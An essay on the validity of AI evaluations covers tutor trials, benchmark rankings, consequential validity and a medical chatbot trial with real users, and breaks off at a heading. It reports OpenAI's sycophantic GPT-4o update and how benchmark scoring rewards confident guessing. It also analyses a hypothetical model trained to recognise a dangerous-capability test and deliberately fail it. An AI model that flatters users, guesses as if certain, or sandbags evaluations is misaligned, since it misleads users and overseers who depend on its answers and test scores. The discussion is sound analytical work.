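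Three randomised trials of AI tutors, all reported in 2026, show how much the results of realistic studies can differ. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half of the mathematics classes to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini, in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers in both groups had the same training. In the Gemini lessons, the teacher set the objectives, pupils worked in pairs with the tutor, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

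An outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used the tutor. Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, roughly enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks. Google and Fab AI defend the change as something that would happen in any classroom. This is reasonable, but the result doesn't show the effect of either model alone.

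In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. In each school, they randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to use the Khan Academy practice platform with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which often included practice software without an AI tutor. Scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, close to the gain expected from earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

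The message logs show limited use of Khanmigo, which may explain this result. Nearly every student (96%) tried it at least once, but the median student sent it nothing on two-thirds of practice days and consulted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The treatment changed during this study too, because Khan Academy set the tutor to open by default in January 2026, partway through the second year.

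In the third trial, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors in several disciplines at a large American public university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course's online system by 0.90. Across all courses, the fall in grades was 0.29 standard deviations and was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimated losses were greater for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

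One possible reason for the differences is that teachers in Sierra Leone built lessons around the tutor, while students in Tennessee had to decide to ask for help. Google and Fab AI consider the teachers' role as essential as Gemini's, but their trial did not test the two separately.

A tutor's effect may depend just as much on what it replaced. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, especially in rural areas, whereas the Tennessee comparison groups had small classes and other software. Liu, Sweet and colleagues suspect that the tutor at the American university drew students away from learning activities that already worked.

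The pupils differed too. In Sierra Leone, each additional standard deviation of prior mathematics skill increased the benefit by 0.195. If that pattern held elsewhere, pupils who began one standard deviation below the trial's average would gain only about 0.06, close to the Tennessee result. The Tennessee students were behind other Americans of their age, but nobody has placed them on the same scale as the pupils in Sierra Leone, so we can't tell whether weaker prior skill explains Tennessee's smaller effect.

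Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance. The Tennessee estimates lie inside the Sierra Leone confidence interval, so these two trials do not clearly conflict. The university trial is harder to reconcile with the others. It differs from them in students, subjects, tutor and outcome measure, so comparing the three trials cannot show which difference was responsible.

A study that covers many settings has a better chance of showing whether a result holds across them. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes a trial with 7,200 students over three semesters, in which instructors designed whatever AI tools they thought would help their own classes. Learning improved, while engagement and satisfaction did not change. This design comes closer to Brunswik's representative design, at least for settings. The trial is good evidence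 that letting instructors design the tools can work at more than one university, but much weaker evidence for any particular tool, because the average combines many different tools.

### When sound studies do not join up

Buyers seldom have one study that covers everything from a benchmark to the consequences of use, so they combine several. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that each study can be sound while the argument built from them fails. Kane's rule that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link applies once the inferences connect, and Reynolds wants evaluators to check that they do.

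Reynolds describes the start and end of each inference by the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. These are close to the five things that may vary between a test and its use. Two studies can be linked only if the end of the first matches the start of the second on all five, or if someone supplies evidence that bridges the difference. A shared label is not enough, because a benchmark and a law firm may both involve "legal tasks" even though the benchmark supplies the relevant texts and the firm's lawyers have to find them.

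In one of Reynolds's invented examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. A separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from an application that searches for its own sources. A firm might wrongly conclude from these results that its checked memos will nearly always be right. If the application overlooks a decisive case in 20% of requests, a fifth of the finished memos could be seriously defective even though both studies are correct, because the benchmark did not test searching and the lawyers were checking for fabricated citations. Reynolds calls this spurious adjacency.

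Vendors advertised commercial legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because the tools drew on authoritative databases. Magesh and colleagues, whose evaluation Reynolds cites, tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in each vendor's responses to more than 17% of queries.

The second kind of failure, transmission failure, can occur even when all five entries match. Suppose the benefits office compares two chatbots, each of which drafts 1,000 letters for officials to check. The one with the higher benchmark score makes errors in 100 letters and the other in 300. Officials catch 90% of all the errors, or 360 out of 400. If they caught 90% of each chatbot's errors, 10 faulty letters from the higher-scoring chatbot would reach claimants, and 30 from the other. But the higher-scoring chatbot's errors may be fluent and hard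 to spot. Officials might catch 63 of its 100 errors and 297 of the other's 300, which is still 360 in total. Then 37 faulty letters from the higher-scoring chatbot would reach claimants, and only 3 from the other.

| Chatbot | Letters with errors | Errors caught | Faulty letters expected at a 90% catch rate | Faulty letters actually sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher benchmark score | 100 | 63 | 10 | 37 |
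| Lower benchmark score | 300 | 297 | 30 | 3 |

The 90% figure was an average over both chatbots, but the calculation needed a separate figure for each. The evaluator used the overall chance that officials miss an error, which equals the chance for each chatbot only if officials are equally likely to catch errors from either one.

A firm can often avoid the chain by testing the whole process on its own work. Reynolds gives the example of a hypothetical firm of employment lawyers in Ontario that tests an AI drafting tool on 200 past requests of each of two types and will accept defects in at most 3% of finished memos. For questions about termination clauses, lawyers' checks reduce the number of defective memos from 38 to 1, and the upper limit on the defect rate is 2.35%, so the firm may use the tool. For questions about notice periods, 18 memos are still defective after the checks, so the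 firm may not use it. The firm makes both decisions without using the benchmark score. In Reynolds's terms, the local evidence has replaced the inference from the benchmark without confirming it. A test of a single system can't show whether scores predict defects, because the system's score is the same for every request.

This evidence holds only while the system stays the same. When there is a new model, database or type of request, the firm has to recheck the links the change affects, although it can usually reuse its questions and marking rules. If a vendor won't keep a version fixed or say what has changed, Reynolds would narrow the permitted use or make it conditional.

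One objection is that Kane's approach already requires evaluators to support every assumption, including those that connect two studies. Reynolds accepts this and presents the audit as a practical way to find those assumptions when developers and buyers produce the evidence separately. Cost is a more serious difficulty, because the Ontario design needs two senior lawyers to prepare answers to 400 requests in advance, though Reynolds describes it as deliberately demanding and allows lighter evidence for narrower claims. The audit also works much better against spurious adjacency, which someone can find by comparing written descriptions, than against transmission failure, which requires knowledge of how systems and reviewers go wrong. The results in the worked example are invented, so they do not show that firms using the audit make better decisions.

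### Whether rankings travel better than scores

A buyer who doubts that 82% will hold might still hope that the best system on the test will be the best in the office. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt supports this kind of hope in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but argues that their rankings replicate to a surprising degree, while their absolute scores do not.

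His evidence comes mainly from image recognition. Rankings of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, largely agree with their rankings on ImageNet, a far larger collection. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

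Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested the claim more directly in 2019 by collecting new test images for ImageNet. Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate* that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The original accuracy figures were therefore a good guide to which model was best, but a badly misleading one to how accurate it would be on new images.

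These results compare one image test with another, so they do not show that rankings carry over when people use the systems. ImageNot also retrained every design on the new data, so its finding applies to rankings of designs, not of the finished products a buyer has to choose between.

Hardt doubts that language-model rankings are as stable. Developers train these models on vast amounts of web text, and a weaker model may rank higher because its training included more material resembling the test. He suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. This would compare the models' potential more fairly, but a buyer who will use the product as sold may care more about how it performs without the extra training.

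Another weakness of benchmarks that combine many tasks is that adding a poor model can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks and B beats A on two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Now add a weak model, C, which comes last on the first three tasks but between B and A on the other two. B's average stays at 1.6, but A now has two third places, so its average rises to 1.8 and B leads.

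Rankings can also fail because the test has the wrong tasks. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) describes early web-search evaluations in which several teams compared systems with and without information about hyperlinks, and concluded that it did not help and probably made results worse. Hyperlinks are extremely useful for web search, but the tasks and the criteria for a relevant result did not represent how people used the web.

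For language models, the evidence on whether rankings carry over from one benchmark to another differs between capability and safety benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on capability benchmarks, such as those for reasoning and knowledge, often agreed about as well across concepts as within one. This is what one would expect if a general ordering of models carried over from test to test, but it makes reasoning hard to measure separately from knowledge. On safety benchmarks, rankings often agreed only weakly, even when the benchmarks concerned the same concept. A study by Jung and colleagues, which Reynolds cites, ranked models by their answers to psychological questionnaires designed for people and then by their behaviour in corresponding tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

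The transport formula also shows how a ranking can reverse. Suppose a rival chatbot succeeds with 80% of experienced staff and 70% of first-time claimants. On the vendor's mix of users it scores 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78%, four points behind the first chatbot's 82%. On the benefits office's mix it scores 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 70 = 73%, eleven points ahead of the first chatbot's reweighted 62%. Such a reversal is impossible if one system does better with every group and the success rates within groups carry over to the office. Before relying on a ranking, the office should therefore check whether the leading system also does better with first-time claimants.

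A reliable ranking may be enough for the office to choose which two chatbots to pilot, but not to decide whether to close the telephone line. For that, the office needs to know how many claimants will fail to get help, because even the best chatbot on the market may fail too many of them. Koyejo compares a benchmark used for ranking to a compass, which shows a direction, and a benchmark used to establish fitness for use to a certificate.

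## Consequential validity: what follows from using the score

If the benefits office closes its telephone line because a chatbot scored 82%, the score affects claimants whether or not it was accurate. Cook and Lineberry (2016), in *Consequences Validity Evidence*, compare educational tests with screening mammograms. Both are interventions as well as measurements because people act on the results, so someone ought to check that the benefits outweigh the harms. Testing specialists broadly accept this, but since the late 1980s they have argued about whether a harmful effect of using a score counts against its validity.

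### Which harms count

Messick, whose work set off the argument, made the effects of interpreting and using scores one of his six aspects of construct validity. He warned in 1995 against treating "consequential validity" as a separate type of validity, and he had a rule for deciding which harms count against validity.

Suppose the benefits office sets its officials a written exam on benefit rules and promotes those who score highest. Officials whose first language is not English do badly. They may have known the rules but struggled with the exam's tangled wording. Messick called this construct-irrelevant variance, which means that scores differ because of something other than the construct, the quality the test is meant to measure. Or the exam may have covered only the simplest benefits, while these officials are experts on the complicated ones. Messick called this construct underrepresentation,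 which means that the test leaves out an important part of the construct. In both cases the harm comes from a fault in the test, so the harm counts against validity.

But the exam may have been fair, and these officials may know fewer rules because the office never sent them on the training course. In that case their scores are accurate, and Messick would call the unequal promotions a problem of social policy. The unequal result can't show which explanation is right, but it gives the office a reason to investigate, for example by rewriting the exam in plain English and seeing whether the gap closes.

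Messick counted effects that have not happened yet among the consequences to consider when validating a test, though he admitted to some trepidation about forecasting them. Evaluators who anticipate a side effect know where to look for it and may have time to prevent it. He also counted good effects, so people who promote a test on the grounds that it will improve teaching should provide some evidence that it does. He suggested comparing a proposed test with other ways of reaching the same goal, such as training everyone instead of selecting a few.

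His definition of validity is hard to reconcile with his rule about harm. The definition covers the appropriateness of both interpretations of scores and actions based on them. An action that does more harm than good hardly seems appropriate, even if the score behind it was accurate. Yet his rule treats that harm as a matter of policy rather than validity. Readers could therefore find support in the same paper for either a narrow or a broad concept of validity.

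### Whether "validity" should cover use

In *Consequential validity: Right concern — wrong concept* (1997), James Popham argued that testers should study consequences but keep the word "validity" for the accuracy of what people infer from scores, because stretching it would cause confusion. William Mehrens made a similar case that year with a medical example. When a man has a raised level of PSA, a protein that doctors measure when they look for prostate cancer, whether the reading indicates cancer is a separate question from what happens to him after treatment.

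Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, develops this into a fuller argument:

1. What a score means and whether anyone should use it for a given purpose are different questions.
2. Evidence on one question cannot make up for missing evidence on the other.
3. Evaluators therefore cannot combine the two kinds of evidence into a single judgement, and nobody has ever produced one.
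4. "Validity" should refer only to what scores mean, and each use should need a separate justification.

His example is a biology exam that pupils must pass to finish high school. Proof that the exam covers the curriculum would not show that schools should withhold diplomas from those who fail. The exam could also still be a good measure of biology even if there were evidence that it makes more pupils drop out.

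Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, disputes the first premise. She argues that evaluators can't collect evidence about what a score means until they know how it will be used. To check whether an exam matches the curriculum, for example, they must choose a curriculum. They should compare the exam with the new standards if a district wants to measure its progress towards them, but with the old standards if it wants to award diplomas to pupils who were taught under those.

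The second premise is hard to deny, but the third does not follow from it. In an argument like Kane's, a strong step can't make up for a weak one either, yet the argument still ends in one conclusion. Shepard replies to the third premise that a combined judgement comes from a programme of research and seldom from a single publication. She cites the National Research Council's studies of IQ tests in special education and of an aptitude test used to refer people to employers.

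On the fourth, Shepard appeals to history. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, a company that used intelligence tests to choose employees for better jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black workers, and the company had no evidence that the tests related to job performance. Shepard says that cases like this led testing experts to rethink validity, and that they then taught courts, officials and parents to understand "valid" as adequate for a purpose. On this argument, narrowing the term now would mislead those people. However, Newton and Baird (2016), in *The great validity debate*, report Daniel Koretz's observation that persistent attempts to teach the broad meaning may not have produced understanding.

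Shepard and Cizek disagree about how much of the action taken on a score is part of its interpretation, as an example from Shepard's earlier work shows. Some American schools gave young children a readiness test and advised the parents of low scorers to delay regular kindergarten for a year. Shepard (1993), in *Evaluating Test Validity*, argues that a correlation between test scores and later schoolwork is not enough to support this advice, and that evidence is also needed that low scorers who wait do better than they would have done without waiting. Comparative studies had found no academic benefit from the extra year and some emotional harm. Cizek could accept all of this and still say that the score was a valid measure of readiness, put to an unjustified use. For Shepard, the schools were interpreting a low score to mean that the child would benefit from waiting, and that interpretation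 was false.

Cizek allows one exception. In an experiment on packing golf balls into cartons, participants sat very close to the assembly line. Men, whose arms are longer on average, were too cramped to work fast, and more of them failed. Their failure rate showed that the test was partly measuring arm length. Cizek considers such cases rare. They are exactly the cases in which Messick would count a harm against validity, so the two agree on the narrow question of what a consequence can reveal about a score.

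None of the contributors to the special journal issue that Newton and Baird introduced denied that evaluators must eventually examine whether a use is appropriate, but they disagreed about whether "validity" should cover that examination. The choice of word may affect whether anyone carries out the examination. Shepard complained in 1993 that investigations that begin with score meaning and leave consequences until last never reach the consequences. She would begin by asking what a testing practice claims to do. Cizek wants evaluators to study use as rigorously as meaning, with methods borrowed from programme evaluation. His list of evidence includes costs and alternatives to testing, whereas Shepard leaves cost out of validity. Even so, a benefits office that followed either of them would carry out much the same investigation.

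The 2014 testing *Standards* come close to Messick's rule. Evidence about consequences bears on validity when an evaluator can trace the consequence to a fault such as underrepresentation. Otherwise, the consequence may still be a good reason to stop using the test. The *Standards* give the example of a personality test that predicts job performance but strikes some applicants as an invasion of privacy. Employers might differ on whether to keep using it, but their decisions would not change what the scores mean. The *Standards* also require anyone who recommends a test because using it will bring some benefit to supply evidence for that benefit.

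This agreed text has not ended the dispute. Newton and Baird found that one contributor defended its definition for being narrow and excluding usefulness, while another defended it for including usefulness. A revision is under way, and AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the people the sponsoring organisations named to lead it.

### How the term reached AI

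Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought Messick's idea into research on the fairness of computer systems. They ask how using measurements shapes the world, and what kind of world people want. They conclude that people should not use measurements in contexts where doing so would compromise values worth upholding.

This goes further than Messick's rule, because it can count against an accurate measurement. In one of their examples, a designer uses a client's standing height to set the height of a kitchen countertop. The measurement may be correct to the millimetre, but if the client uses a wheelchair, the countertop will be out of reach. In another of their examples, the measurement is faulty. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up wages received over a one-month period that started when the person applied. Someone who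 received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and the system would cut their benefit.

Jacobs and Wallach also describe models that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The models estimated a patient's future needs from future costs. Black patients had poorer access to care, so they had cost less than equally ill white patients. In one model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. In Messick's terms, access to care was a source of construct-irrelevant variance, and the harm counts against validity under both his rule and theirs.

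*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies consequential validity to claims about AI models in general, listing it alongside content, criterion, construct and external validity. Messick had warned against treating it as a separate type in this way, though the label does little harm if evaluators still trace a bad effect to its cause.

A larger but less noticed change was in what the score measures. In most of Jacobs and Wallach's examples, the system's output is itself the measurement. A hospital's model scores a patient, and staff use the score to allocate care, so using the score and using the system are the same act. A chatbot's benchmark score instead describes the system. Somebody acts on that score, and the chatbot is then used for something else.

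### Using the score and using the system

To find the effect of using a score, the benefits office would compare what happened with what would have happened if it had decided without the score. To find the effect of using the chatbot itself, it would compare what happened with what would have happened without the chatbot.

Suppose the office would have bought a chatbot anyway, but chose product A over product B because of the test score. The table shows how many claimants miss a payment each month in two hypothetical cases.

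| | No chatbot | Product B, the choice without the score | Product A, the choice with the score | Effect of using the score | Effect of using the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 20 | 100 | 60 | 40 fewer miss a payment | 40 more miss a payment |
| Second version | 100 | 30 | 60 | 30 more miss a payment | 40 fewer miss a payment |

In the first version, the score correctly steered the office away from a much worse product, but claimants would have been better off with no chatbot. In the second version, the chatbot cut missed payments by 40%, but the score still led the office to choose the wrong product. A trial comparing product A with no chatbot would reveal the harm in the first version but not the bad choice in the second.

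When the score decides whether the office buys a chatbot at all, the two comparisons are the same, because without the score there would be no chatbot. Neither comparison captures the incentive for vendors, including those the office never buys from, to tune their products to the test.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring helps explain why language models confidently state falsehoods.

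Take a model that has an answer in mind and a 30% chance of being right. If it guesses, it scores 1 point 30% of the time and 0 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.3. If it admits that it doesn't know, it scores 0. Guessing is better, and it would still be better if the chance were 1%. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points:

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8

The model now scores higher by answering "I don't know". In general, if p is the chance of being right and k is the penalty for a wrong answer, a guess scores p − k(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). For a penalty of 3, p must be above 75%.

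Ordinary scoring can also rank the less reliable model first. For example, two models might each face 100 questions. The first reliably answers 60 correctly and guesses on the other 40, with a 30% chance of being right each time, so its expected result is 72 right and 28 wrong. The second reliably answers 64 correctly and responds "I don't know" to the other 36. Ordinary scoring gives them 72 and 64, although the second reliably answers more questions and gives no wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the first model's expected score falls to 72 − 84 = −12, while the second's stays at 64.

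Scores of this kind influence training in two ways. Developers compare versions of a model on well-known benchmarks and tend to keep the version that scores higher, which may be the one that guesses more. Reinforcement learning uses scores more directly. The developer has the model attempt a question many times, grades each attempt, and adjusts the model to make attempts with above-average grades more likely. Suppose the model guesses in half its attempts at a question, with 30% of those guesses correct, and declines to answer in the other half. If wrong answers carry no penalty, guesses average 0.3 points and refusals 0, so the overall average is 0.15 and training makes guessing more likely. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, guesses average −1.8 and the overall average is −0.9. Refusals are now above average, so training makes them more likely.

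Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They doubt that adding a few tests for false statements will help as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing, and they propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions. When OpenAI announced the paper, it published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. Ranking by accuracy alone puts the older model two points ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

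Messick's 1995 paper gives a tendency to guess as an example of construct-irrelevant variance, which is variation in scores caused by something other than what the test is meant to measure. If people read a benchmark score as a measure of what a model knows, the reward for guessing is a flaw in the measurement, and the false statements it encourages are evidence against reading the score that way. The score is accurate if people read it only as the share of questions answered correctly, and the harm then comes from using it to choose models.

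The scoring explains only part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues trace some false statements to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and cannot reliably learn facts that rarely appear in it. Penalising wrong answers also requires a judgement about how much worse they are than no answer. A benefits office might set the penalty high for questions about appeal deadlines and low for questions about opening hours. Ordinary scoring also rests on a judgement, that a wrong answer is no worse than none, which hardly anyone would defend for appeal deadlines.

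### When approval became a training signal

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it very sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI published an explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. In training the update, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI thought each change might have contributed, and believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The episode therefore does not show how much the ratings alone contributed.

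OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release.

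Messick's rule handles this case well because the harm came from something the rating measured by mistake. OpenAI used a thumbs-up as a sign that an answer was good, but it also reflected the pleasure of hearing agreement, and training increased both. Testing with real users, rather than only on a computer, did not ensure consequential validity here. The misleading ratings and the favourable results of the trial before release both came from people using the product for their own purposes, while the doubts came from testers whose impressions were not scored.

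### A proposal to limit AI by perplexity

A score can also become part of a rule. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, published by The Next Web in November 2026, reports a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

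Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better prediction. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every word (in practice, every piece of a word) that might come next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is the square root of 1/16, or 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

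Perplexity has some appeal as a measure, since nobody has to write exam questions or agree on how to mark them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with others on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limits based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

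These objections are connected, because the predicted shift in research is a consequence of construct underrepresentation. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without improving its predictions of the next word in a newspaper article. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its model in ways that perplexity does not measure. It could also let the model's predictions of ordinary text get slightly worse, which would raise its perplexity without harming customers. Neither tactic would help if perplexity captured everything that mattered about capability. Messick would therefore count the shift against using perplexity in this way.

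Kaplan's objection is a forecast, because no company has yet worked under such a limit. Both companies would also be bound by whatever measure they agreed on, so neither is disinterested. But nobody has made the choice yet, and Messick thought that anticipating consequences was most useful at that stage. Perplexity could still be a good measure of how well a model predicts text, and researchers could keep using it for that while rejecting it as a legal or contractual limit.

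### An accurate test of a harmful ability

Messick's rule is harder to apply to a test that works. Suppose researchers build a test of how well a model can write messages that trick benefit claimants into revealing their bank details. In controlled trials with volunteers, the scores predict the messages' success very well. The researchers publish everything, including the program that marks the messages, so that developers can see which models need stronger safeguards. An unscrupulous developer then uses the program's marks as a reward in training, and its model's score rises from 20% to 70%.

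What this means depends on how the model does with new tasks and new volunteers. If it succeeds 25% of the time, training mostly taught it to get high marks from the marking program. The score has become badly inflated, but claimants are in only slightly more danger than before. If it succeeds 68% of the time, the score is still accurate, and the developer has built an effective tool for fraud. By Messick's rule, the test loses validity only in the first case, even though the second does far more harm.

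Cizek would find nothing odd in this, because the scores mean what the researchers said they meant, and publishing the marking program and using it in training each need a separate justification. The training plainly lacks one. Jacobs and Wallach would say that nobody should use the measurements in this way. Shepard would look at what the researchers claimed. They were right if they said that the test identifies dangerous models, but any claim that publishing it would make claimants safer needed evidence, and the outcome counts against that claim.

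A well-meaning developer can cause a different problem by training its model to fail the test. The score might fall from 70% to 2% while the model still succeeds at 60% of new tasks, because it has learned to recognise the test's scenarios and write weak messages for them. An office that trusted the 2% would drop its safeguards. Here the harm does come from an inaccurate score, and all of the writers above would object.

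The researchers could reduce both risks by publishing the results and keeping the tasks and the marking program private, so that developers couldn't train against them directly. But outsiders would then find it much harder to check whether the test measures what the researchers say it does.

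## The case against tests run without users

When a vendor runs a thousand written questions through a chatbot, someone has already done the claimant's part by deciding what to ask, including the facts that matter and putting them clearly. Critics of in-silico tests think this undermines most of what people conclude from the scores. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When people use an AI system, the outcome depends on what they ask, what they leave out, what they believe and what they do next.
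2. In-silico tests hold these things fixed or remove them.
3. The resulting loss is large, and it differs between systems and between users, so nobody can correct for it by subtracting a constant.
4. In-silico tests therefore give weak support to claims about what happens in use.

The first two premises concern ecological validity and the third concerns external validity. Consequential validity becomes relevant when someone acts on a weakly supported claim.

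Few people would dispute the first two premises, so the argument depends mostly on the third. A test can leave out something important and still be useful if the effect of leaving it out is predictable. If every chatbot scored 30 points lower with claimants than on the vendor's questions, the benefits office could subtract 30, and the best product on the test would still be the best with claimants. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that score the same model twice, once alone and once with people using it.

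### The Oxford trial of medical self-assessment

The best-known experiment of this kind is reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined the lists into a marking key. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a very severe headache at the cinema.

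The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine they were at home with the symptoms, choose a course of action and list the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned participants to four groups, three of which used a language model. These were OpenAI's GPT-4o (340 people), Meta's Llama 3 (343) and Command R+ (314), which searches the internet before it answers. Llama 3 was the 70-billion-parameter version, according to *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), which re-examines some of the conversations. The 301 people in the control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Each person answered one or two scenarios, and each group supplied 600 responses.

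The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and the same two questions, with no participant involved. The models did very well at naming conditions and moderately well at choosing a course of action.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Named one while talking to a participant | Drop in points | Chose the best course of action when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 29.0 | 64.7% |
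| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 32.2 | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 17.6 | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models did much worse than the models did alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, that ratio would put the control group at about 47%.

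The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario, so about 26 percentage points were lost by the time the model replied. At least another 34 points were lost between the model's reply and the participant's final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models made mistakes too. One gave too much weight to a passing mention of Saudi Arabia. In another case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

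Participants also found it hard to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their selection was only slightly better than the models' suggestions. Some of the second loss may be due to these shorter lists, because a response counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition.

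Nobody in the trial was ill, and participants had a written list of symptoms. A frightened person might describe a headache more fully, or forget half the details. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), a defence of laboratory experiments, argues that whether results generalise depends more on what a situation means to participants than on how real it looks. By that standard, the trial is good evidence about people who don't know which symptoms matter, but weaker evidence about frightened people.

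The results are strong evidence that the loss differs between models. When the models were tested alone, GPT-4o scored 16 points higher than Llama 3 at choosing a course of action. With participants, GPT-4o's score fell by more than 20 points, while Llama 3's drop was too small to distinguish from chance. A buyer who paid more for GPT-4o because of that 16-point lead would have gained very little.

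### Exam questions and simulated patients

The researchers checked whether two kinds of test run without users could have predicted these results. The first used 236 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, all about conditions that appeared in the scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for doctors. But for a given model and scenario, the exam score was almost no help in predicting how participants would do. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

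For the second test, the researchers replaced each participant with a simulated user. They gave a language model the scenario and the two questions, told it to act as the patient, and had it consult one of the three chatbots. They ran ten conversations for every combination of scenario and chatbot, or 300 in all.

The simulated patients were too successful, choosing the right course of action in 57.3% of conversations and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. They were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose wrongly, whereas real participants given the same combination often disagreed.

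Simulated patients mostly did not find the same scenarios hard as real people did, so an evaluator could not simply adjust for their better performance. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher at choosing a course of action, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher, and for two of the three chatbots even that relationship could have been chance. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. The simulation was a simple one that used only prompting, so its failure does not rule out better ones.

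### The same exam questions with and without a person

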